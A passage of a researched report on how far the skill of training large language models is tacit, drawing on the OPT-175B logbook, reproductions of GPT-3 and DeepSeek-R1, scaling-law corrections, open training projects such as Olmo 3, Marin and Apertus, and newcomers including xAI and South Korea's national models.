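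The SmolLM3 and GPT-4.5 bugs were of the same general type, which makes these stories plausible but does not confirm them. If they are true, money and experienced staff together do not guarantee a good run. Patel asks whether such faults form a short list that a developer can work through once, after which training becomes routine. His source expected new ones to appear at each new scale. Followers will eventually learn the whole list from published accounts and corrected software if it is short, but if it keeps growing, whoever trains the largest models will always need people who can find faults that nobody has seen before.

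Formal tests miss some faults too. The Hugging Face team found one while post-training SmolLM3, by chatting with unfinished versions of the model. The team's software had deleted every system message from the training examples. System messages are the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.

### Deciding when to step in

Sometimes developers can see that a training run is in trouble but find it hard to know what to do about it. The best public record of this comes from OPT-175B, which Meta trained on 992 GPUs as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing all its notes, including the full daily logbook. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post, describes the logbook as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

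Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that, over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. The loss also kept diverging, meaning that it shot up and did not come back down. The team could usually recover by returning to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, and it learned to choose copies from points where two internal measurements looked healthy. It also tried a different method of adjusting the weights, saw progress stall, and changed back. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the project, the job was running only between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time.

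The OPT team worked out how to handle problems in its training run as it went along. By the end, it had turned part of what it learned into a rule it could publish. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), which lists public training logbooks, recommends them as one of the best sources on handling unstable runs. At least some of this judgement can therefore be passed on in writing, although readers still have to recognise the same situation in their own runs.

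OpenAI's staff described similar decisions three years later. They said they almost always launch a run with many problems unresolved, because waiting for a perfect start would take unreasonably long. During the run they watch many noisy measurements, which one of them compared to "reading tea leaves", according to Deciphr AI. A team member guessed that things that look really bad turn out to be fine about half the time. A less experienced team would presumably do worse, either by stopping runs that were fine or by continuing runs that were failing. Neither mistake would show up in a published paper, and nobody seems to have measured how much experience helps.

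### The same model with fewer people

Some of the same developers also say that training has become much easier. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, if they had enough compute. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, OpenAI staff estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, which had taken hundreds. (Deciphr AI's notes attach the hundreds to GPT-4.5, but the contrast is just as large either way.)

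These estimates and the stories of silent bugs and tea leaves are about different models, so they need not conflict. Nobody had trained GPT-4.5 before. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company could not have trained it with exactly the software it had used for GPT-4, because no single cluster was big enough and the run had to span several. Retraining GPT-4 would mean repeating a job whose problems OpenAI had already solved. Few people have the skill to train a model more advanced than any before it, but much of that skill is built into software and standard designs as developers move on to newer models.

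Recovery from hardware failures, for example, has become largely automatic. The OPT-175B team restarted its run by hand at least 35 times while using about 1,000 GPUs. Two years later, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs. Foreman reports 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, but the software recovered from 99% of them automatically. With the OPT team's methods, a run of that size would have needed people to restart it around the clock.

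By 2026 such software was no longer confined to the richest companies. One evening in May, a training run at Argonne stopped at step 37 without an error message. After half an hour with no progress, a monitoring program shut the job down, replaced one of the machines and restarted the run with nobody present. The program could not identify the faulty machine, so its choice was a guess. The software is free, and Foreman explained the system to an audience that knew supercomputers but might never have trained a language model.

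Standard designs also save effort. According to Hugging Face, nearly every successful model starts from an existing one. Alibaba's first Qwen models began with the Llama design, and Kimi K2 began with DeepSeek-V3's. A developer who does this gets the results of thousands of others' experiments without needing to know why each choice works.

OpenAI's estimate is the less encouraging of the two for an outsider, because it assumes OpenAI's own staff, code and infrastructure. It means that five to ten people chosen from one of the world's most experienced teams, using private software built by hundreds of colleagues, could reproduce one of their own company's models. That is good evidence that the work now needs fewer people, but little evidence of how skilled they must be. Outsiders don't have access to the knowledge built into OpenAI's software.

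Hugging Face's estimate is closer to an outsider's position, because much of what it relies on is public. But it covers only the main pretraining work, and the company says a team needs more people for post-training or multiple languages. The estimate also comes from a group that had trained several generations of models, so its figure of three people doesn't necessarily apply to good programmers without that experience.

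OpenAI's recent history suggests that experienced people still matter at the frontier. In December 2025, less than a year after OpenAI finished GPT-4.5, Chen told Core Memory that the company had spent the previous six months "building that muscle of pre-training" and assembling a "superstar team" to do it. He also stressed the engineering needed to make the software slightly faster and the arithmetic reliable, without which a run could not use so many GPUs.

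Yet in the same interview Chen called AI a "very shallow" field, in which a newcomer can get to the frontier after three to six months on a project. He suggested reproducing a well-known program that learned to play Atari games, which is how he entered the field himself, in his spare time while working in finance. Such a project is a good way to understand current ideas and begin contributing new ones, but it doesn't teach anyone to keep thousands of chips working together for two months. A newcomer could plausibly learn the ideas quickly and still need much longer to learn to run the machines.

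Argonne has one of the world's largest supercomputers and long experience of running such machines, so its progress gives some idea of how far free software takes a capable group. By August 2026, according to Foreman, it had finished two models with 2 billion parameters and was partway through two runs at 20 billion, but its run at 80 billion had broken down. The supercomputer uses Intel chips, whereas most AI developers use Nvidia's, so the team maintains its own version of a standard training program. In seven weeks it merged in outside changes 46 times, and any of these merges could have altered its results without warning. Some of the skill built into free software is specific to its makers' hardware, so a group with different chips has to supply the equivalent skill itself.

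## Attempts to rebuild models from published descriptions

Reproduction attempts test tacit skill more directly than developers' accounts of their own runs do, because a second team works from what the first published and either matches the result or falls short. A few cases are documented well enough to show roughly whether a shortfall came from missing skill, undisclosed detail or a lack of compute.

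### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 but did not release the weights. The first successful deliberate copy was published 23 months later. Ben Cottier investigated the delay in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, using case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He counted a model as a copy if it had the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. Meta's OPT-175B, the model with the public logbook, was the first to qualify.

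Most of the 23-month gap has causes other than a skill barrier. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, only seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and companies in Israel and China had roughly comparable models by the end of 2021. None of them was trying to copy GPT-3 exactly, but a team that can build a comparable model could presumably have built a copy. Meta's own project took 78 days by Cottier's count, so for most of the 23 months Meta had not started.

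Google took about 18 months to overtake GPT-3 with its PaLM model. A former Google engineer told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but might not have made such a model a priority. Cottier concluded that the leading developers mainly lacked confidence that much larger language models would be worth the money. GPT-3 gave them a reason to believe it, as the British bomb test of 1952 had done for France.

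Skill and money mattered more for everyone else. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, only AI companies with more than $10 million in capital built a publicly known model of its class, some of them working with universities or governments. Cottier judged that access to compute was the main obstacle and expertise the next biggest. He estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as labour on an average project, with a range from 3 to 81 times. The labour figure counts only salaries, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right people.

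| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

The figures in brackets are Cottier's 90% ranges. Meta needed fewer than half as many people and about an eighth of the money, but little of the saving came from greater skill. Its chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and it could use free software, published in 2021, for spreading a large model over thousands of chips. The totals are also less precise than they appear, because Cottier had no records of what either company spent on exploration and assumed that total compute was usually about three times that of the final run.

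EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was founded to copy GPT-3 but fell well short. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and performed worse. Two people did most of the work, and the cloud company CoreWeave paid for all the hardware.

Lack of ability does not seem to be the main reason the group stopped there. Its chips ran at about 38% of their theoretical speed, compared with 46% or 58% for Google's PaLM, depending on the measure. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group was short of compute and could not spend as much on testing as on training. GPT-NeoX-20B used about 30% as much compute as GPT-3.

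Biderman's account supports the view that experience helps. EleutherAI had already trained several models with between 1 and 6 billion parameters, and she said it was not working things out from scratch. Its members also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, much as the British laser builders telephoned laboratories that had a working laser. Even so, she thought they "probably got a bit lucky". So EleutherAI is not an example of novices succeeding from papers alone. But its smaller model does not show that the group would have failed at full size with enough chips.

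### Trading skill for money

Cottier also tried to work out how far money can make up for inexperience. He wrote the compute budget for copying GPT-3 as

B = Q × C × K × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final training run, and C is the list price of renting enough chip capacity for one operation. K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute, so it rises with every ablation, mistake and abandoned attempt. D is the share of the list price the team pays, which is lower for a company with its own chips. U is utilisation, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed the team achieves.

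At 2022 prices, Q × C was about $0.82 million. That is what training GPT-3 would have cost a team that paid the list price, made no trial runs and used its chips at full speed. Real teams make some trial runs and don't reach full speed, so their budgets also depend on the other three numbers.

| Budget | U | K | D | Cost by the formula | Team Cottier had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | $0.98 million | One of the top AI laboratories |
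| $3 million | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million | A startup with at least $10 million in capital and four engineers with a year's experience each |
| $10 million | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6 million | Four people with two years' full-time experience between them |

Experience in the last column means work on models with at least a billion parameters. A team with the smallest budget has to get the full-size run almost right on the first attempt, which Cottier thought only the top laboratories could do. In his summary, he puts that budget at about $2 million (range $0.5 million to $5 million) and the number of capable laboratories at three to seven. A team with the largest budget can use four times as much compute on experiments and mistakes as on the final run, and still rent its chips.

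Part of the difference between the top and bottom rows comes from D, which mostly reflects who owns the chips, not skill. If the expert team also rented at 63% of the list price, it would pay about $2.1 million, against $8.6 million for the less experienced team. On these numbers, inexperience multiplies the compute bill by about four. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier it would not be shocking if a team learning everything from scratch used ten times as much compute on exploration as on the final run. That would raise the bill to about $19 million.

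Cottier was only 70% confident that these conclusions were correct to within a factor of two. He chose the experience levels by intuition, drawing mainly on PaLM and GPT-NeoX-20B. The formula wrongly implies that utilisation rises linearly with experience, and the model leaves out how long a project takes and how hard it is to set up an organisation to run it. The model also doesn't describe a team with no experience. Cottier thought the core team needed at least two years of relevant experience in total, whatever its budget.

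The cost model is still useful because it expresses missing skill as a cost that a rich organisation can pay. The extra cost was about $6.5 million for a model like GPT-3. For a training run a hundred times as expensive, the same multiplier would add $650 million, which few organisations could afford to waste. Nobody knows whether the multiplier stays the same at that size.

### Scaling laws

Some of the most useful knowledge about training is how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. To find the best balance, researchers train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate to large models.

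In 2020 OpenAI published an influential scaling law for choosing a model's size, and DeepMind contradicted it in 2022. According to OpenAI, the best model size grows with compute raised to the power 0.88, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 7.6 times larger and use only 1.3 times as much text. DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5, which means increasing both by a factor of 3.2 and using roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. DeepMind tested this rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger ones trained with similar compute. Developers had used OpenAI's law to help choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so a faithful copy of GPT-3 would also have been too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

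DeepMind's suggested explanation for the disagreement turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's law and then changed the choices behind it one by one. They used more than 900 training runs, on models of up to about 900 million parameters. The table gives their results on one of two text collections, and the results on the other were similar.

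| Step | Exponent | Growth of the best model for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choices | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Lower the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the settings for each model size | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

OpenAI had left the last layer of the network out of its compute estimates, which made them about 10% too low for larger models and about 90% too low for the smallest. It had also given every model the same warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, and some small models spent most of their useful training in it. It used the same amount of text per step for every model, so the small ones took only a few hundred steps. DeepMind had blamed the disagreement on the way OpenAI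 lowered the learning rate, but correcting this made little difference, and the result in the last row of the table agrees with DeepMind's without that correction.

OpenAI's paper described these choices well enough for Porian and colleagues to copy them. Nobody had kept them secret, but neither company had recognised how much they mattered. Similarly, the laser's builders had long thought a property of its transformer unimportant. Here, though, a university group found the answer through inexpensive experiments and could then explain it in writing. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached part of the explanation at even lower cost, without training any models for its main result. It generated artificial results from DeepMind's formula, counted parameters as OpenAI had, kept to OpenAI's small model sizes, and got an exponent close to 0.73, the value in an adjusted version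 of OpenAI's law.

DeepMind's paper also contained mistakes. It estimated the law by three methods. Two supported the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, but the third implied about 70. The stated margin of error was also impossibly small. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the results of about 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their fit to these results gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

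DeepMind's published formula fit its data poorly partly because one exponent was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which biased part of the prediction by about 13%. The more precise figure was in a comment in the paper's source file. The other cause was a program that averaged errors instead of adding them, and so stopped searching for the best fit too early. Besiroglu and colleagues first reported the poor fit, and one of DeepMind's lead authors then explained the program's fault. Both faults could be explained in a sentence or two, so the missing knowledge was undisclosed rather than tacit.

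The published error also affected estimates of how easily others could catch up. Cottier used DeepMind's rounded formula to calculate that a developer could match GPT-3's expected loss with about a third of its compute by training a smaller model on far more text. By that estimate, EleutherAI had used almost enough compute for GPT-NeoX-20B but had mainly divided it badly between model size and training text. With the corrected formula, the same calculation gives about 60% of GPT-3's compute, or twice what EleutherAI used. The corrected figures are uncertain too, but they make a shortage of compute a better explanation for the group's result.

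Some gaps in a description are harmless. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts DeepMind listed for its 50 models differed by up to 15.2% from the standard calculation based on their designs. They repeated the analysis with each plausible set of counts and still got an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Resolving the discrepancy before training a model would have been wasted effort, much like the British laboratory's attempt to machine its laser electrodes too precisely.

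Incomplete descriptions are common in this field. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Forty described how the models were trained, but only 28 described how the curve was fitted, 19 came with analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or saved models needed to check the result. Researchers could have written all this down. *(Mis)Fitting* proposes a checklist to get them to do so, which would not help if the missing knowledge were tacit.

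Leading developers can also do well without fully understanding the methods they use. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's second method, a popular shortcut that Meta used when planning Llama 3. It reports that the method overestimated the best amount of training text for Meta's largest model by about 60%. At that scale, following the estimate would waste about 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million (range $0.4 million to $2.9 million). A newcomer who copied this method would also have lost only a few per cent, far less than the factor of four in Cottier's example. Failed runs and idle chips probably cost inexperienced developers more than a slightly wrong formula.

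### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek taught it to do this largely through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each update makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. DeepSeek published the weights and the general method. But it did not publish its training data or many of the settings, as *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains.

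DeepSeek had also tried the method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which gave outsiders an unusually fair test because they could start from the same model. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong followed the published method from the same starting model and scored 30%. A lack of chips is unlikely to explain the gap, since ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies.

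The team then made five changes, one on top of another.

| Training method | Score | What the change did |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 30 | |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | Ignored answers that ran into the length limit, instead of punishing them |
| + Clip-higher | 38 | Let unlikely words become likelier more quickly, so that the model kept trying different approaches |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | Introduced a penalty that grew gradually as an answer neared the limit |
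| + Token-level loss | 42 | Gave every token equal weight, so that long answers counted for more than short ones |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | Skipped problems that the model always or never solved |
| DeepSeek's result | 47 | |

Dynamic sampling shows how simple such a fix can be once someone has thought of it. The published method generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens with more problems as the model improves. The team replaced these problems with ones the model solved only some of the time. This change produced the largest single gain in the table, though it might have helped less if the team had made it first.

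The full recipe beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The team published it with its code and data in March 2025, about eight weeks after R1 came out. Each change is described in a few sentences and equations, so the knowledge that closed the gap was not tacit. It had been undisclosed, or possibly undiscovered, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the company had used the same fixes. Yu and colleagues suggested only that DeepSeek may have left critical details out of its paper, and noted that several other groups had also struggled to match its results.

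Finding the fixes probably took skill. Several members of the team had written another paper the same month on why a related training method collapses when a model reasons at length. They tracked the length and variety of the model's answers during training to find what was going wrong. They also warned that small differences in data or settings can grow into large differences in the result, and that well-reasoned changes often disappoint. A less experienced group with the same 30% score might have spent months on the wrong problem, but it would not have needed the team's skill to use the recipe after March. Tacit skill may therefore protect a developer's lead only until one capable competitor solves the problem and publishes the answer.

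Many of the other groups trying to reproduce R1 at the same time chose an easier method than reinforcement learning. They collected problems, had R1 write out solutions, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. DeepSeek had done this with 800,000 unreleased examples, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Light-R1 reached 73.0% at the same size with fewer than 80,000 examples, and AM reached 72.7% with 1.4 million. One group got 57.1% from 817 carefully chosen examples. With smaller models, outside groups did much worse than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5%, while the best of four outside attempts at that size scored 36.7%. The groups started from different versions of Alibaba's models, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

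These projects show that others could reproduce the behaviour of DeepSeek's smaller models without its data. They are much weaker evidence on whether anyone else could have built R1 itself, because they trained on solutions generated by R1. The reinforcement-learning projects are better evidence on that point, but they were much smaller than the original. R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the outside projects in the survey used models with 32 billion or fewer, most of which came from Alibaba or had already been trained on R1's answers. Limited compute is probably the main reason they used smaller models, but it is uncertain whether the published fixes would have been enough at full size.

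Some of the reported scores may also be too high because test problems got into the training data. Only two of the projects that trained on written solutions described proper checks for this, and Light-R1's developers found problems from one popular mathematics test in several of the public collections.

### From papers to shared software

Even a well-written recipe is of little use to someone who cannot turn it into working code. Most people who train models with reinforcement learning use free software packages, called frameworks, that provide this code. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, searched the histories of seven frameworks for methods from recent papers. Clip-higher, one of the ByteDance-led team's methods, appeared in a framework a day after the team's paper, and the others appeared within 17 days. By October 2026, all seven frameworks offered clip-higher and six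 offered dynamic sampling.

ByteDance maintains one of the seven frameworks, which helps explain the speed. But outsiders also did much of this work. Pan counted 70 separate additions of recent methods that at least three frameworks had adopted. Named people who hadn't written the method's paper made 40 of them, and the paper's authors made only 6. The rest were by people whose identity was unclear, or involved methods first described in blog posts without a list of authors. If these methods had depended on tacit skill, so many outsiders could hardly have added them.

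Of 1,598 general training methods published between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 reached any of the seven frameworks. Among the methods that were added, the median time from the paper's first appearance to the method's arrival in a framework was 30 days. The number of new methods per quarter grew more than fivefold over five quarters, but only five to seven from each quarter were added within 180 days.

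Maintainers had publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the remaining methods, and nobody had ever proposed adding most of the others. A method's absence from the frameworks is therefore weak evidence that it does not work. So many methods have been published that a newcomer's difficulty is now knowing which to trust. The frameworks' selection offers some guidance, and it seems to favour methods with evidence from large models. Among the 2025 papers Pan compared, 41% of those whose methods were included had tested them on a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the others. The share of papers with released code was 44% in both groups, so releasing code made no visible difference.

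The frameworks also include some of the methods large developers use. Pan read technical reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found 8 of the 13 most widely adopted methods in them. But only four of the reports named one of the seven frameworks, and most of the others described in-house systems. OpenAI's report on its open-weight model gave no details of this part of its training.

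Users may not know when to turn on a method that the software includes. Only one of the 37 methods was active by default in every run. The frameworks' public discussions offer some evidence of how users fare, although most people who run into trouble probably never post about it. Among 7,075 threads, Pan found 48 in which someone reported a training failure. In 23 of these, the user described a run that had collapsed or become unstable but did not name a cause.

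## New developers and fully open training projects

The teams that rebuilt GPT-3 and R1 had a fixed target, but a new developer has to catch up with one that moves.

The best-documented newcomers are fully open projects, which publish their training data, code and intermediate copies of the model as well as the final weights. They compete with models of similar size and don't try to match the largest ones. Their results are therefore good evidence about whether outsiders can train a model well, but weaker evidence about whether they can reach the frontier.

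### Three fully open models of 2025

Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit with about 200 staff. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from scratch took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes salaries. It also excludes most of the research, because Ai2 had already developed the training recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days. Theory offers little guidance for this phase, so the team repeated each stage with different settings, and it lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to instability.

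Marin, which began at Stanford University, had far fewer people. By June 2025, when it started training its own 32-billion-parameter model, the team was down to one full-time research engineer, with a few PhD students advising when they had time away from their dissertations. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) recounts that on most days one person kept the run going while mostly working on other Marin projects. Google supplied the chips and benefits if people believe that good chips make large teams unnecessary. Even so, one engineer is far fewer than the nine who worked round the clock on OPT-175B.

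The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. In September 2025 they released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a public supercomputer. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the successor, lists a core team of 23, three leads and more than 90 other contributors.

The table compares the three pretrained models on Ai2's tests. The compute column gives estimates for the main pretraining run, based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

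| Model | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Maths | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin 32B | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus used about six times as much compute as Olmo 3 and scored lower on all of these tests. Part of the reason is that the Swiss team chose to train on text in more than 1,000 languages, use only permissively licensed sources, and remove pages whose owners had later opted out. Ai2 also designed these tests to guide its own work, and Marin and Olmo 3 tied on Marin's set of 42 tests. But Xu and colleagues think the learning rate for Apertus's 70-billion-parameter model was probably too low as well, which is the kind of mistake experience is supposed to prevent.

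Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from September 2024, beat all three on each measure, with 64.7, 48.3 and 82.2. After post-training, Olmo came closer to its rivals. Ai2 trained the reasoning version for another 21 days on 224 chips and released it as Olmo 3.1 Think. It scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, against 80.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which came out about eight months earlier and used roughly six times as many tokens. The gap was wider on a test of graduate-level science, where Olmo scored 57.5% and Qwen 67.3%.

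Ai2's previous model of this size had scored 4.6% on the same mathematics competition. The next one nearly matched a leading open-weight model, after other developers had shown how to train models to reason. Some of the improvement came from other developers' models, because Ai2 trained on examples of long reasoning that those models had written.

Nathan Lambert, who led much of Ai2's post-training, writes in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that the team was too slow to react to reasoning models and had first hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025. His career is one example of how long the skill takes to acquire. He had a doctorate and a background in reinforcement learning, but learned about language models only in 2023. By the autumn of 2024 he was leading a project that set out to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3, starting from Meta's own pretrained model.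 That is much quicker than the five to ten years that weapons designers said it took to train a recruit, although people whose careers went less well seldom write about them.

### What the small teams got wrong

Marin's run produced many more loss spikes than its 8-billion-parameter predecessor. The team trains in public, so outsiders could watch, and Marin's retrospective records their advice. Some said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Experienced people would presumably have agreed more if they shared a reliable feel for loss curves.

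The spikes became persistent after about 70,000 steps. The team tried limiting the size of each update, skipping suspicious steps, rebuilding the records that guide the updates, and changing the method of adjusting the weights, but none of these worked. It then switched the half-trained model from the Llama 3 design to that of Alibaba's Qwen 3, which differs only in having an extra step that keeps some internal numbers within range. The spikes disappeared, and the model recovered within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the run.

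The fix was in a published design, and a team that had started from that design might never have had the problem. Marin's engineer still had to work through several wrong answers before finding the fix. Marin then had to repeat the final stage of training because some of the mathematics data was contaminated and a faulty shuffling method had disturbed the loss. Bad shuffling had also caused problems for the SmolLM3 team.

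The Apertus 1.5 team had to discard the first training run of its smaller model for two reasons. Doubling the learning rate had helped in small trials but did not help in the real run. The text mixture was also missing its best English web pages, mathematics and code, because the data was scattered across team members' personal directories and the launch program found only part of it, without showing an error message. The loss eventually recovered but the test scores did not, so the team restarted with the old learning rate and the full mixture.

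The second fault was a failure of organisation more than of skill, because a written list of datasets would have prevented it. The learning rate is harder to get right. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team tested candidate rates on a saved copy of the earlier Apertus, using tens of billions of tokens, and this time doubling the rate was correct. The team now has a method that others can copy, but no rule that gives the right rate for both model sizes.

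### The 2026 successors

Xu and colleagues published Apertus 1.5 in October 2026. They trained the smaller of the 2025 models on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more, and added images, sound and an optional reasoning mode. They say that fully open models still trail their open-weight peers. On questions about scanned documents, for example, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 86.2% with reasoning on, and an Alibaba model of the same size scores 95.7%. The 70-billion-parameter version is hardly better than the small one at most image tasks, partly because the team cut its run short to free the machines for the next Apertus model, a shortage of computing time that more skill would not have fixed.

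Marin, led by Percy Liang's group at Stanford, has moved on to a mixture-of-experts design with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. Before the run began, the team publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252. Liang (2026) announced in May, in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, that the result was slightly better than predicted. The forecast publicly tested an academic team's judgement of whether results from small trials hold at full size, though the run used only about a twelfth of the compute of Marin 32B. The project also has more help than in the summer of 2025. Open Athena, a new nonprofit that gives academic laboratories engineers and compute, counts Marin as its most significant effort, according to a talk announcement by ARC.

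Ai2 has not replaced its flagship. In March 2026 it released a smaller experimental model, Olmo Hybrid, which reached Olmo 3's quality on 35% fewer tokens, according to the unsigned directory labindex. Ai2's news page lists new training software for large mixture-of-experts models in October, but no new Olmo of that kind. Ai2's chief executive left in March 2026 to work on larger models. The board's chair told GeekWire that research at extreme scale is extraordinarily expensive, and that the board had to ask whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep pace. The board faced this question even though Ai2 had a $152 million award from the American government and Nvidia, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced new machines two months later.

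Lambert complains more about methods than about hardware. He judges that fully open recipes for post-training are "about as far behind as they ever have been" and that the gap is growing. A year earlier, when Ai2 released Olmo 2 32B, The Decoder reported his estimate that open-source systems trailed closed ones by about 18 months.

### Newcomers with large budgets

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released its first model that November. In February 2025, just under two years after its founding, its Grok 3 scored about as well as the best hosted models of the time. xAI had built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis and then doubled it, which gave it 100 to 200 times as many chips as Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Its founding team came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and similar places. The case shows how fast a developer with both money and experienced people can move,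 but not what the money would have achieved alone.

DeepSeek is a better test, because few of its staff had worked for a leading American developer. A Chinese hedge fund set up the company in 2023, and DeepSeek released R1 about a year and a half later. DeepSeek reported that the chip-hours used to train V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.576 million. Ettinger and colleagues mention that figure as an example of the usual way of reporting costs, which covers much less than a project needs. DeepSeek also started with some relevant experience. The hedge fund had been buying Nvidia chips and running large clusters for its trading research for years, so the company inherited people who could keep such machines working.

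Arcee AI, a small American company, had mostly adapted other developers' models until it decided to stop treating pretraining as "someone else's job". It trained two small models and then Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes the last run as so big that "you either laughed or got nauseous". The author had expected either a very good model or an expensive embarrassment, and two months later the company had a model it was pleased to release. Trinity Large is cheaper to train than its size suggests because only a fraction of its parameters are active at a time, but a company new to pretraining still finished a model more than twice the size of GPT-3 on what seems to have been its first attempt at that scale.

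### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

South Korea has tried to use government policy to produce capable AI developers. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build national models from scratch with state support. It planned to eliminate some teams at each stage. Within about five months, all five had a model ready to present.

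An argument then broke out over whether the models were really Korean. In January 2026 the head of another startup claimed that Upstage's 100-billion-parameter model derived from one by the Chinese company Zhipu, because some of the weights in the two were almost proportional. Those weights belong to a part of the network that tends to look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised. Naver, however, acknowledged that its model used a ready-made component from Alibaba to process images. The ministry dropped Naver and NC AI from the programme that month, citing the borrowed component in Naver's case.

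The ministry's distinction between copying a design and copying weights is sensible for judging skill, because only a team that copies the design still has to run the training. A claim that a newcomer has caught up is therefore little evidence of skill until it is clear which it copied, and a company may have commercial or political reasons to be vague about this.

### DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei chips

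The best-known failure by a capable developer came in 2025, when DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* relays a Financial Times report, and SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) relays a Reuters report that cited three anonymous sources.

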